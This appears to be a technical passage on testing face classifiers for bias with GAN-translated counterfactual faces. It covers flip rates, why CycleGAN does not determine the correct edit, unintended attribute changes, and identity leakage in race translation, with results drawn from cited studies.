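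A tester can report other measures besides the flip rate. If the model gives a score $f$ between 0 and 1, the *signed change in score* is the average of $f(x') - f(x)$ over the pairs, where $x'$ is the edited version of $x$. Denton and colleagues prefer this to the average absolute change, which they consider less closely related to systematic bias. They also count flips from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from flips in the other direction. Their smile classifier was more sensitive to edits of faces with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so a flip rate also depends on how many borderline faces the test set contains.

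*Latent Imitator* (2023) tested another smile classifier on faces whose apparent sex a GAN had edited. An hour of testing produced about 5,000 unfair samples from 50,000 test cases, and the flips tended to go in one direction, with women labelled as smiling and men as not smiling. The method is designed to generate unfair samples, so the rate of one in ten is not an estimate for ordinary photographs.

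A tester who knows the correct answers can also measure *error against a true label*. Suppose a classifier detects the smile in 90 of 100 smiling faces. After an edit that doesn't change the mouths, it misses 12 of those 90 smiles but detects two of the 10 it had missed. The flip rate is 14%, and the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the classifier had missed all 100 smiles both times, the flip rate would have been zero despite an error rate of 100%.

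For the age classifier, this measure would distinguish flips that turn a right answer wrong from flips between two wrong answers, which the flip rule treats alike. The measure is less useful for an identity classifier, because the true label of a translated face is unclear.

Training a classifier to lower its flip rate can widen the gap in error rates between groups on unedited photographs. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* reports this for a classifier that detects blond hair. The researchers edited apparent sex with a diffusion model and kept 230 of 720 pairs after five people checked each one. An ordinary classifier changed its answer on 10.26% of these pairs. Training it to respond alike to the original and edited versions of a face reduced this to 2.53%, but the gap between men and women with the same true hair colour grew from 47.10 to 51.01 points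 on real photographs.

Hair length may explain this. Changing only the length of the hair flipped 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 20.37% of the retrained one's. Retraining had made the classifier rely less on facial signs of sex but more on hair length, which is correlated with them. The researchers then added a second training objective, which pulled the new classifier's responses to each pair towards the ordinary classifier's average response to that pair. This reduced the gap to 13.23 points, with a flip rate of 4.44%, but accuracy fell from 95.53% to 93.08%.

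### Edited faces before, during and after training

In *Counterfactual Fairness for Facial Expression Recognition*, Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes compared three ways of using edited faces to repair a classifier that sorts faces into seven expressions, such as happy, afraid and neutral. They used RAF-DB, a collection of labelled faces, with 11,512 images for training and 2,876 for testing.

Their generator was STGAN, an attribute editor already trained on CelebA. They used it only to lighten skin, because its edits of age and sex were less stable and GANs could not yet darken skin effectively. About 77% of the people in the test set are labelled Caucasian, so most of the pairs probably compare a light-skinned face with an even lighter one.

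The first method works before training and simply adds an edited copy of every photograph to the training set. The second works during training. The network processes both versions of a face, and training minimises

$$\alpha\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x')\big) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct expression a low probability, $\alpha$ is a weight of 1.5, and $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer for the original. The last term is small when the network gives that same answer a high probability on the edited face. If the probability is 0.9, the term is 0.11, and if it is 0.3, the term is 1.20. This term rewards agreement even when $\hat{y}$ is wrong, so the first two are needed to keep the answers accurate.

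The third method, applied after training, changes predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 in favour of minority groups. This makes sense for loans, where one outcome is better for the applicant, but it is less clear which answer favours someone when the choice is between fear and sadness.

The table gives the results Cheong and colleagues report for each method and for all three together. The group ratio is the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest, so 1 means equal accuracy. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives both images the same answer, or 1 minus the flip rate.

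| Method | Accuracy | Group ratio | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| During training | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| After training | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

Combining the methods gave the best accuracy, but it hardly improved consistency over the second method alone, and the combined classifier still changed its answer on 38% of the pairs. The group ratio was highest for the original classifier, although Cheong and colleagues say all three methods improved the ratio. The original classifier's overall consistency of 0.30 is also doubtful, because their breakdown by sex and race has values from 0.34 to 0.41, and an overall average can't be lower than every group's.

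By that breakdown, lightening the skin changed the original classifier's output for about 61% of Caucasian and African-American faces and 63% of Asian ones. Skin tone seems an unlikely reason for so many changes in groups that were mostly light-skinned already. The original classifier had been trained only on real photographs, so traces of STGAN's processing may have affected its output. If so, the gains in consistency may largely reflect training on STGAN's images. Cheong and colleagues could have checked this with faces passed through STGAN without lightening, but they report no such comparison.

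## Why matching two sets of faces does not fix the right edit for one face

Flip rates and retraining on edited faces both depend on each edited face being the right counterpart of its original. CycleGAN's training doesn't guarantee this, even if it succeeds completely, because many different translators can satisfy the training objective and it doesn't distinguish the right one from the others. A separate problem arises if the two sets of photographs differ in anything besides the sensitive attribute, such as how often people smile. A translator then has to copy that difference too, and one that changed only the attribute would have a worse loss.

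### Many translators fit equally well

In the example with single brightness values, where A is {0.2, 0.3, 0.4} and B is {0.6, 0.7, 0.8}, the rules $G(x) = x + 0.4$ and $F(y) = y - 0.4$ match the sets perfectly and have no cycle error. The same is true of $G(x) = 1 - x$ and $F(y) = 1 - y$. This second $G$ turns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which are the values in B, and $F$ turns them back. But this $G$ also turns the darkest face of A into the lightest face of B. An auditor who used it would compare faces 0.6 apart in one pair and 0.2 apart in another, whereas the uniform shift makes every pair 0.4 apart.

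De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) point out in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* that any one-to-one pairing of two finite sets meets both requirements. There are six ways to pair two sets of three faces, and 3,628,800 ways to pair two sets of ten. In their example, a translator from photographs to paintings could turn every beach into a mountain and every mountain into a beach.

The cycle-consistency loss keeps two faces in A from becoming the same face in B, but it doesn't affect whether each face has the right partner. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) still says that the loss "resolves this ambiguity".

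*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) describes all the perfect solutions using *measure-preserving automorphisms*. A measure-preserving automorphism is a reversible rule that rearranges the images in a set but leaves the set statistically the same. For the three values in A, $m(x) = 0.6 - x$ is such a rule, since it swaps 0.2 with 0.4 and leaves 0.3 unchanged.

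Suppose $G$ and $F$ are perfect. Apply $m$ before $G$, and undo it after $F$, to get $G'(x) = G(m(x))$ and $F'(y) = m^{-1}(F(y))$. The inputs to $G$ have the same distribution as before, so its outputs still match B. The cycle still closes, because

$$F'(G'(x)) = m^{-1}(F(G(m(x)))) = m^{-1}(m(x)) = x$$

With $G(x) = x + 0.4$ and $m(x) = 0.6 - x$, the new translator is $G'(x) = 1 - x$. Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that for any two perfect solutions, exactly one automorphism of A turns the first into the second. There are therefore as many perfect translators as automorphisms of A, counting the one that changes nothing.

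Continuous quantities have automorphisms too. If brightness follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean $\mu$, then $m(x) = 2\mu - x$ reflects every value about the mean. With a mean of 0.3, it turns 0.4 into 0.2 and 0.25 into 0.35, but the distribution stays the same because the curve is symmetric. In several dimensions, if the Gaussian's spread is equal in all directions, every rotation about the mean is an automorphism, so there are infinitely many. Shrestha and Fu (2024) proved in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that practically any continuous distribution, symmetric or not, has a continuous automorphism other than "change nothing".

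A horizontal flip is a plausible automorphism for photographs of faces. If people in set A are as likely to look left as right, flipping every picture leaves the set statistically the same, so a translator that changes race and flips the picture fits as well as one that only changes race. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, note that DiscoGAN, which uses the same kinds of loss as CycleGAN, sometimes turned cars into cars in the mirrored pose. An auditor would notice a flipped face immediately but would find it harder to notice that face shapes had been exchanged between people.

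### What the identity-mapping loss adds

The original identity-mapping loss, which penalises changes to images already in the target set, does not remove the ambiguity. In the brightness example, it has the same value for both solutions. $G(x) = x + 0.4$ changes each value in B by 0.4, and $G(x) = 1 - x$ changes them by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The same holds for $F$. A flexible network could bring this loss to zero and still pair the faces wrongly, by using $1 - x$ for values below 0.5 and leaving the others unchanged.

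Moriakov and colleagues analysed a different version, which compares each image with its own translation, like the formula that Zhang and colleagues print. It also gives the two brightness rules equal penalties. In general, they proved that replacing $G$ and $F$ with $G'$ and $F'$ gives a total loss of at most

$$\max(C, 1)\,\mathcal{L}(G, F) + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|m(x) - x\|\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}(G, F)$ is the total loss before the replacement, $\alpha$ is the weight of the identity term, and $C$ limits how far $m^{-1}$ can stretch the distance between two images. If $m$ moves images only slightly, the wrong translator costs little more than the right one. A larger weight makes this limit less restrictive, but it also discourages the intended edit. They therefore advise against CycleGAN for critical tasks, such as medical imaging, in which the two sets differ a great deal.

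They tested this on brain scans, translating between two types of MRI image, T1 and FLAIR, of the same patients. They compared each trained translator with a version whose output they had flipped horizontally. The table gives the test loss for both, and the similarity in decibels (higher is better) between the translated and true FLAIR scans.

| Weight of identity term | Loss | Loss when flipped | Similarity to true scan | Similarity when flipped |
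|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity term, the flipped output has only a slightly higher loss, although it is a much worse picture of the patient's brain. When the identity term has a weight of 10, flipping makes the loss five times as high. So this version of the term can exclude an automorphism that moves many pixels. But the translations hardly improved, and raising the weight further did not consistently help.

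### Why trained networks often do better

CycleGAN often turns a horse into a zebra in the same pose, which would almost never happen if every pairing were equally likely. Galanti and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks of limited size can represent only simple rules, and pairing images arbitrarily requires a complicated one. In their smallest example, which translates one line segment into another, a network with two hidden neurons can learn only two perfect solutions. One keeps the points in order and the other reverses them, so even a network this small can learn a mirror-image mapping.

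They also varied the number of layers in DiscoGAN, which they trained to translate between male and female celebrities. With six layers, the average cosine similarity between the face embeddings of the men and their female versions was 0.269. With eight, the number DiscoGAN's developers used, it was 0.103. The larger network's outputs matched the target set better but resembled their inputs less. A more thorough change of sex is unlikely to explain the lower similarity, because a sex classifier's accuracy on the faces hardly differed (0.932 and 0.940).

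De Bézenac and colleagues found that CycleGAN tends to make small changes. Their set A contained pictures with a 0 on the left or a 1 on the right, and set B had the positions reversed. A translator can turn an A picture into a B picture either by changing the digit in place or by moving the same digit to the other side. CycleGAN changed the digit in 99.9% of test images and never moved it.

They propose to make this preference explicit by choosing the translator with the lowest total cost, where the cost measures how different each image is from its translation. For a wide range of cost functions, there is exactly one such translator, but which one it is depends on the cost function. With a different cost function, their method moved the digit correctly in 83.4% of test images. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* also assumes minimal change. For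 faces, the smallest change in pixels may not be the smallest change in the person's apparent age or identity, so choosing a cost function involves deciding what the counterfactual should preserve.

None of these tendencies is reliable. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate a set of handwritten digits into the same set, for which the obvious solution is to change nothing. Instead, it learned to swap digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Their network had a fully connected layer in the middle and no shortcuts from early to late layers, which makes copying the input harder. Galanti and colleagues looked for such swaps with DiscoGAN and found none, even though they rewarded the network for outputs that differed from its input. The two experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of network.

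In *On Unsupervised Image-to-image translation and GAN stability* (AlAila, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2024), retraining CycleGAN did not reliably reproduce the same results. An auditor can therefore train several translators from different starting points and compare their edits of the same face. If the edits differ, the training does not determine the edit. Matching edits would be weaker evidence that it does, since CycleGAN was perfectly consistent on the digits whose position it never changed.

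### Matching labelled subgroups

Shrestha and Fu reduce the number of solutions by matching several subgroups at once. They label traits that the translation should preserve, and use a separate discriminator for each. In the brightness example, suppose the faces at 0.2 and 0.3 in A have dark hair, as do those at 0.6 and 0.7 in B. The rule $G(x) = 1 - x$ now fails, because it sends the dark-haired faces to 0.8 and 0.7, and the face at 0.8 does not have dark hair. A translator could still send 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6. If the men are also labeled, at 0.2 and 0.4 in A and at 0.6 and 0.8 in B, that mapping fails too, because it sends a man to 0.7. Only $G(x) = x + 0.4$ is left.

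The proof assumes that every image in A has exactly one true counterpart in B and that the subgroups are *sufficiently diverse*, meaning that for any two separate regions of image space, at least one subgroup has a different share of its images in each. If each pair of labels has at most a $\rho$ chance of failing this diversity condition, the method finds the true translator from $I$ labels with probability at least $1 - \rho^{I(I-1)/2}$. For $\rho = 0.5$ and four labels, that probability is over 98%.

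In one experiment, the translator had to rotate handwritten digits by 90 degrees, and each of the ten digits had its own label. The average perceptual distance from the correct picture was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for CycleGAN with its identity-mapping loss. Shrestha and Fu also translated celebrity photographs into cartoon avatars and back, using labels for sex and hair color (black or other) that an existing model had assigned. Their results looked better than CycleGAN's, but they could not measure how well the faces corresponded, since nobody knows the correct avatar for a photograph. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) extended the approach from GANs to flow matching, another way to train generators.

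For a race translator, suitable labels might include sex, expression and glasses. Zhang and colleagues matched faces by sex, a simple version of this idea. Real labels are broad, however, and matching on them still leaves thousands of smiling women interchangeable.

### One true pair

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved that a single correct pair can be enough to determine the right edit. Their main condition is on the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. For every input pixel, there must be a group of output pixels whose only shared influence is that input pixel. This is plausible if each part of the output depends on only a small part of the input.

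The proof first narrows the translators to those with the fewest nonzero entries in this table. These can differ from the true one only by reordering the pixels and rescaling each pixel's values separately. Requiring a match to set B then leaves finitely many candidates, such as reflections about the mean, and the known pair eliminates the wrong ones. A reflection $m(x) = 2\mu - x$ changes every face except the mean, so the wrong translator gives the wrong answer for the known face unless that face lies exactly at the mean. In the brightness example, knowing that 0.2 should become 0.6 rules out $1 - x$, but knowing that 0.3 should become 0.7 would not, because both rules agree on that face. In a continuous distribution, the chance of picking such a face is zero.

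One pair was enough for rotated digits, with an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN. Turning outlines of shoes into rotated photographs took ten pairs, because the sparsity condition holds only approximately for real images and training doesn't find the exact optimum. The method also required replacing a common normalisation layer that makes every output pixel depend on the whole image. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only exact pairs and that the sparsity condition may not hold for every task. The condition could easily fail when changing the sex of a face if the right jaw shape depends on the rest of the face.

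A true pair exists for the shoes because anyone can rotate a photograph, and for brain scans because a hospital can scan one patient in two ways. Researchers translating between two kinds of single-cell measurement can't get a true pair, because the first measurement destroys the cell. Even so, there is a definite answer to what the second measurement would have shown for that cell.

For race and sex, there is probably no single correct counterpart of a face to discover. The theorem assumes that some true rule generated set B from set A, but nobody produced the photographs of Caucasian people by transforming photographs of African people. An auditor could commission an artist to draw a counterpart, or use a brother and sister as a pair. The drawing would express one view of what the change involves, and siblings differ in much more than sex. Training on such a pair could make the translator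 more predictable, but it would reproduce the auditor's definition of the edit rather than confirm it. A correct edit is more plausible for skin tone alone, because a graphics program can render the same head with two skin colours.

Shrestha and Fu recognise that one image may have several correct translations, a case their theory doesn't cover. If one man has many equally plausible female counterparts, there is no single right translator to find.

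### Differences that the translator has to copy

Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in A smile, and 60 of every 100 in B do. If the translated faces match B perfectly, 60 of every 100 smile, so at least 20 must have gained a smile. More may gain one if others lose theirs, but gains minus losses always equal 20.

If $M$ is a smile detector that never makes a mistake, its flip rate on these pairs is at least 20%, and all or most of the flips go from "not smiling" to "smiling". The detector has described every picture correctly, but the flips look like a bias in favour of group B. The right edit, which changes only race, is not among the perfect solutions here, because it would leave 40% of the faces smiling and a discriminator could use the difference from group B to detect the translated faces.

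The cycle-consistency loss doesn't prevent the extra smiles, because $G$ can mark them with a faint trace that lets $F$ remove them. Real translators match the target set imperfectly, so they may add fewer than 20 smiles, but better training brings the number closer to 20.

*Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) argues that researchers should expect such differences whenever they collect two sets separately. *Controlling biases and diversity in diverse image-to-image translation* (Wang, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes a translator meant to add make-up. The faces without make-up were mostly men and those with make-up were women, so it turned men into women with make-up.

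Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested the effect by varying only the target set. They trained 11 CycleGANs to translate brain scans from FLAIR to T1. Half of the FLAIR training scans showed a tumour, while the share of T1 training scans with a tumour ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They ran each model on the same 300 test scans and used a separate classifier to judge whether each translated scan showed a tumour.

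The more tumours there were in the target set, the more the classifier found in the translations. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when the target set was healthy, and added them to healthy patients' scans when the target set contained tumours. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but its errors can't easily explain a trend across 11 translators given the same scans. Cohen and colleagues also trained a model on true pairs, using only pixel differences and no discriminator, and it was much less affected. It failed mainly when the training scans contained no tumours. The experiment used scans rather than faces, but the losses are the same, so CycleGAN could add a smile just as easily.

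Similar problems occur in face editing. In *FairFaceGAN*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2020) studied edits that are supposed to change something like hair colour or baldness and leave sex, race and age alone, which is the reverse of a fairness test. Two existing editors, StarGAN and Fixed-Point GAN, also tended to change skin colour, give women moustaches, put make-up on men or make people look older.

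To measure this, they trained a network to recognise sex, race and age, and compared its internal features for the original and edited faces. With $\mu_o$ and $C_o$ for the mean and covariance of the features of the originals, and $\mu_e$ and $C_e$ for those of the edited faces, the distance is

$$\|\mu_o - \mu_e\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_o + C_e - 2(C_o C_e)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of zero means that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance. StarGAN averaged 25.94 and Fixed-Point GAN 24.50, but the averages hide large differences between edits. For StarGAN, giving women bags under their eyes scored 3.25 and giving them blond hair scored 135.7. The measure does not show whether sex, race or age had changed.

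The best version of FairFaceGAN reduced the average to 4.35. It uses two new losses, one that separates the information needed for the edit from everything else and one that penalises changes in the features of the same recognition network that computes the score. The second loss makes the comparison partly circular, but a version with only the first still reached 13.91. When 73 people compared the edits by eye, they chose FairFaceGAN's as the best at preserving sex, race and age 54% of the time, against 34% and 11% for the other two.

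Wang and colleagues had used a similar penalty, based on a classifier for the trait they wanted to preserve. They found that the classifier's features also carry unrelated information, which can block the intended edit, so they compressed the features first. Both remedies work only for traits that someone has identified in advance and can train a network to recognise.

### What balancing the sets can repair

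The simplest remedy is to choose photographs so that a trait is equally common in both sets. If half the people in each set smile, the translator no longer has to add smiles. Shrestha and Fu's subgroup matching should have the same effect without discarding any photographs, because it compares smiling faces only with smiling faces.

Even if half the faces in both sets are smiling, a translator may not keep each face's expression. One that reverses every expression also produces 50% smiling faces. On its pairs, a perfect smile detector would have a flip rate of 100% and an average score change of zero. An auditor can detect this by counting how many faces gain the trait and how many lose it. If 26 in 100 faces gain a smile and 6 lose one, a 20-point difference between the sets explains the net change, but not the 6 losses or the 6 gains that offset them.

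Balancing traits one at a time can also leave their combinations unbalanced. Both sets may have the same share of smiling people and the same mix of ages, while the smiling people are mostly young in A and mostly old in B. A translator would then have to change the age of some smiling faces, or the expressions of some young and old ones. Balancing every combination is hard because ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, and many of these would have few photographs or none. Balancing a trait also requires a label for it, and face datasets rarely record details such as lighting or camera.

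Some traits are so closely tied to the sensitive attribute that the two sets can't have equal shares of them. Very few women have beards, so an auditor who wants to change apparent sex can't find enough bearded women to match the bearded men. Leaving bearded men out of the training photographs would balance the sets, but the translator would then be unreliable on men with beards, so the auditor couldn't use it to test how $M$ treats them.

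## How changing race also changes who the person appears to be

Two sets of photographs balanced for age and expression still show different people, and some features that distinguish individuals, such as nose width and eye shape, also differ between racial groups. Translating a face from one group to the other can therefore also change the features that identify the person, a failure called *identity leakage*.

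CycleGAN's objective encourages changes to identity, because any change that makes a translated face look more like the photographs in B reduces the loss for $G$, and none of the losses measures whether the person's identity is preserved. Suppose a woman in A has unusually wide-set eyes, which very few people in B have. Moving her eyes closer together makes her face more typical of B, even if the spacing has little to do with race and is what her friends would recognise first. If $G$ removed everyone's unusual features, the translated faces would vary too little, and a good discriminator could detect them for that reason. But $G$ could restore the variety by giving her somebody else's distinctive feature, which would not make her more recognisable.

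How much a change in apparent identity harms a fairness test depends on the model being tested. A face recognition model may be correct to give the translated face a new name, but the test may still count this as unfair. Detecting a smile doesn't require identifying the person, but the translation may also change the mouth, which could affect the result.

### Translated faces as training data

Yucer and colleagues used CycleGAN to reduce racial gaps in face recognition. Training a network on African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian versions of each person, all labelled with the same identity, should teach it to identify people by features other than race. This depends on the four versions still looking like the same person.

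Six CycleGANs, one for each pair of racial categories, translate faces in both directions, giving 12 mappings. They were trained on 25,000 same-gender pairs of faces from BUPT-Transferface.

They then made three translated versions of every photograph in a balanced subset of VGGFace2, a large collection sorted by person. The subset had 1,200 people, 300 in each category. They trained recognition networks with and without the new faces and tested them on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 verification pairs for each group. Adding the new faces raised average accuracy with all three training losses they tried, by 1.51 points with the ordinary classification loss (Softmax), 0.44 with CosFace and 0.38 with ArcFace. The last two losses also enforce a margin between the embeddings of different people.

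Yucer and colleagues' translated faces were useful as training images when labelled with the original person's identity. This is weak evidence that identity survived, because extra training images often help even when crudely altered, and the study did not compare the translated faces with faces altered more simply, such as by recolouring.

The results were more mixed on the full training set of 8,631 people. Caucasians dominated this set, so Yucer and colleagues translated only the other three groups. The table gives ArcFace's verification accuracy in percent.

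| Group in RFW | Original photographs only | With translated faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 89.45 | 90.10 | +0.65 |
| Asian | 87.61 | 87.73 | +0.12 |
| Caucasian | 94.71 | 93.72 | −0.99 |
| Indian | 91.21 | 90.50 | −0.71 |
| Average | 90.75 | 90.51 | −0.24 |
| Standard deviation across groups | 2.91 | 2.45 | −0.46 |

The spread in accuracy narrowed, but partly because the two groups with the highest accuracy got worse. The accuracy gap between Caucasian and Asian faces shrank by 1.11 points, 0.99 of which came from the drop in accuracy on Caucasian faces. The Asian gain of 0.12 points is about seven pairs out of 6,000, which could easily be chance. Yucer and colleagues conclude that their method improves accuracy on minority groups by 1% on both kinds of training set. That is roughly right for the balanced subset, but on the full data the average for the three non-Caucasian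 groups rose by only 0.02 points.

### The trade-off between changing race and keeping identity

Yucer and colleagues also checked whether the translated faces looked like the intended race. Their race classifier, trained on the same face dataset as the translators, assigned only 49% of them to the target category. A translator that copied its input would score close to zero, because the classifier would usually assign the copy to the original race. Using more pairs and training for longer raised the share assigned to the target category, but face recognition then got worse overall.

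One proposed explanation is that CycleGAN keeps changing the face after the main racial features, such as skin colour, eye structure and hair colour, match the target set. At that point, it can reduce its adversarial loss further only by reducing the remaining differences, so it also changes features that show who the person is. The new faces keep the original name in the training data, so the recognition network is trained to treat faces that look like two people as one.

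An auditor who uses such a translator has the same problem. After short training, many faces have hardly changed race, so $M$ looks fairer than it is. If the translator succeeds on 49% of faces, and $M$ changes its answer on 20% of those and none of the others, the measured flip rate is only 9.8%. After longer training, more faces change race, but more of the flips may be responses to a new identity. Discarding every face that the race classifier rejects would also raise the success rate, but the remaining faces are probably those that changed most in other ways.

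The trade-off is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Yucer and colleagues give no figures for the longer training, and artefacts in the images could also have harmed recognition.

Medical images provide better evidence. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) examined three methods of editing photographs of the retina and found that all of them preserved identity less well as the edits became stronger. When one method was set to produce the most successful edits, readers judged the original and edited images to be different eyes more often than the same eye. For two of the methods, a milder setting preserved identity better with little loss of realism or edit success. The same may be true of faces, in which case it would be worth testing several lengths of training rather than simply choosing the one that produces the most convincing faces.

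### Three race translators compared

In *Towards Inclusive Face Recognition Through Synthetic Ethnicity Alteration*, Chandaliya, Raja and colleagues (2024) measured identity more directly. They trained CycleGAN, StarGAN and FGAN, a GAN designed for changing race, on 15,000 faces from each of three groups, labelled Asian, Black and Indian. They then translated photographs from RFW and used four face recognition systems to compare the results with original photographs of the same people.

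Their main table labels its numbers as verification rates (the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts) in the caption, but as false non-match rates (the share it rejects) in the header. Each cell has two numbers, one with false matches limited to 0.1% and one with a limit of 0.01%. The numbers must be verification rates, because they fall as the limit tightens, for example from 74.82 to 49.49 for one system on real Asian faces, and a tighter limit cannot reduce the share of rejected pairs.

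The table below gives the rates at the tighter limit for a version of ElasticFace, one of the more accurate systems. The column for real photographs covers unedited faces from the starting group.

| Translation | Real photographs | CycleGAN | StarGAN | FGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian to Black | 99.87 | 90.77 | 59.93 | 98.75 |
| Asian to Indian | 99.87 | 97.86 | 71.30 | 99.44 |
| Black to Asian | 99.80 | 90.83 | 75.13 | 99.86 |
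| Black to Indian | 99.80 | 93.15 | 81.21 | 98.64 |
| Indian to Asian | 99.83 | 88.84 | 82.22 | 99.66 |
| Indian to Black | 99.83 | 91.11 | 92.22 | 99.66 |

By this measure, CycleGAN's faces usually still pass as the same person. The system rejected between 2% and 11% of them, compared with at most 0.2% of the real pairs. Chandaliya and colleagues say CycleGAN retains identity better than the other two, but FGAN has the highest rate in every row. Treating the numbers as error rates wouldn't support their claim either, since StarGAN would then come first in five of the six rows. The original table also seems to contain copying errors, because the same pair of numbers (59.73 and 30.60) appears for two different generators and two different translations. Small differences between cells are therefore not worth interpreting.

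FGAN's high match rates could mean that it preserves identity or that it changes very little, because a translator that copied its input would match almost perfectly. Chandaliya and colleagues found that FGAN did shift skin tone towards the target group, so it wasn't simply copying. But they did not run a race classifier on the translated faces, so it is impossible to tell whether FGAN avoids the trade-off between changing race and preserving identity, or preserves identity only by changing race less.

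Chandaliya and colleagues also show cases in which CycleGAN and StarGAN failed badly, turning a woman whose forehead was partly covered into a man. The cause may have been the covered forehead or a difference between the training sets, which they balanced by ethnicity but, as far as their description goes, not by sex. If one group's photographs include more men, a translator has to turn some women into men to match them. An auditor who used the original and translated images to test for racial bias would be changing race, sex and identity at once.

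### Adding a recognition network to the training

An obvious remedy is to penalise changes of identity during training. Taigman and colleagues had done this for cartoon avatars, and Huang, Kratzwald and colleagues (2017), in *Face Translation between Images and Videos using Identity-aware CycleGAN*, added a similar penalty to CycleGAN. With $\varphi$ for a recognition network that turns a face into an embedding, the *embedding loss* for two sets of photographs is

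$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|\varphi(G(x)) - \varphi(x)\|_2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|\varphi(F(y)) - \varphi(y)\|_2\big]$$

The bars with the subscript 2 mean the straight-line distance between two embeddings. Unlike the original identity-mapping loss, this loss applies to the faces the translator is supposed to change, and it isn't affected by pixel changes that leave the embedding the same.

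Huang and colleagues translated between still photographs and short videos, not between racial groups. They compared three versions of their system: one without an identity term, one with a penalty on pixel differences between a face and its translation, and one with the embedding loss, using FaceNet as $\varphi$. The table gives the average distance (lower is better) between a face's FaceNet embeddings before and after translation, for celebrity faces and for PaSC, a collection of everyday photographs and videos.

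| Identity term | Photo to video, celebrities | Photo to video, PaSC | Video to photo, celebrities | Video to photo, PaSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0611 | 0.0523 | 0.0675 | 0.0678 |
| Pixel differences | 0.0493 | 0.0486 | 0.0621 | 0.0610 |
| Embedding loss | 0.0428 | 0.0356 | 0.0538 | 0.0504 |

The embedding loss reduced the distance by 20% to 32%, but it trains the translator to reduce this same distance, measured with the same frozen network. The pixel penalty doesn't target this distance directly and still reduced it by 7% to 19%. A translator can also learn patterns that bring two embeddings closer without making the faces look more alike. The sample images are more independent evidence, and Huang and colleagues judged that the embedding loss kept identity best in those too. They also noticed that its images weren't always the most realistic, and suggested that the identity term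 might be too strong.

Testing with a different recognition network removes part of this circularity. *h-Edit* (2025) describes a method that can swap one person's face for another's. This method and two competitors used the same ArcFace network to guide the swap and to score it, which could have favoured them. When the method's developers rescored all the methods with other networks, including FaceNet and VGG-Face, a rival called DiffFace came first every time.

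### When the recognition network responds to race

Changing the scoring network doesn't help if every network's embeddings encode race. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) points out that software can derive a person's race and sex from a face embedding, and that recognition systems give higher similarity scores to people who share these traits. An embedding loss therefore penalises the change of race as well as any change of identity.

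Even an edit that changes only race can greatly reduce the similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited faces. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first determined by race and the second by everything else about the person. The original face has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a perfect edit reverses the sign of the first number, giving (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, which many verification systems would reject. An edit that went only halfway, to (0, 0.8), would score 0.8, and an unchanged copy would score 1. Training that rewards similarity would therefore favour the copy, as would a researcher who ranked translators by similarity.

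Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and race probably accounts for a much smaller part of them, but a stronger embedding loss would still tend to weaken the edit. A network whose embeddings didn't depend on race would give a better measure of identity. According to the 2021 paper, recognition from features unrelated to race and sex seems possible, with some loss of accuracy.

A second weakness is that recognition networks distinguish people better in some groups than in others. Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, generated thousands of artificial people and kept a new face only if its embedding was far enough from all the earlier ones. This filter rejected many children because the network could not tell them apart. Among the remaining faces, those most similar to real people appeared to be East Asian, and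 Colbois and colleagues suspect that the network also performed worse on that group. An embedding loss based on such a network would hardly penalise a translator for turning one child into another.

The same weakness affects the threshold for calling two faces the same person. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested recognition systems with a single threshold for all groups. On BFW, a collection of real photographs, White faces had 0.17 times the average false-match rate and Indian faces 1.70 times. The same threshold is therefore a stricter test of identity for White faces than for Indian ones. The differences between groups were negligible on synthetic passport photographs and large on synthetic surveillance images, so picture quality matters too.

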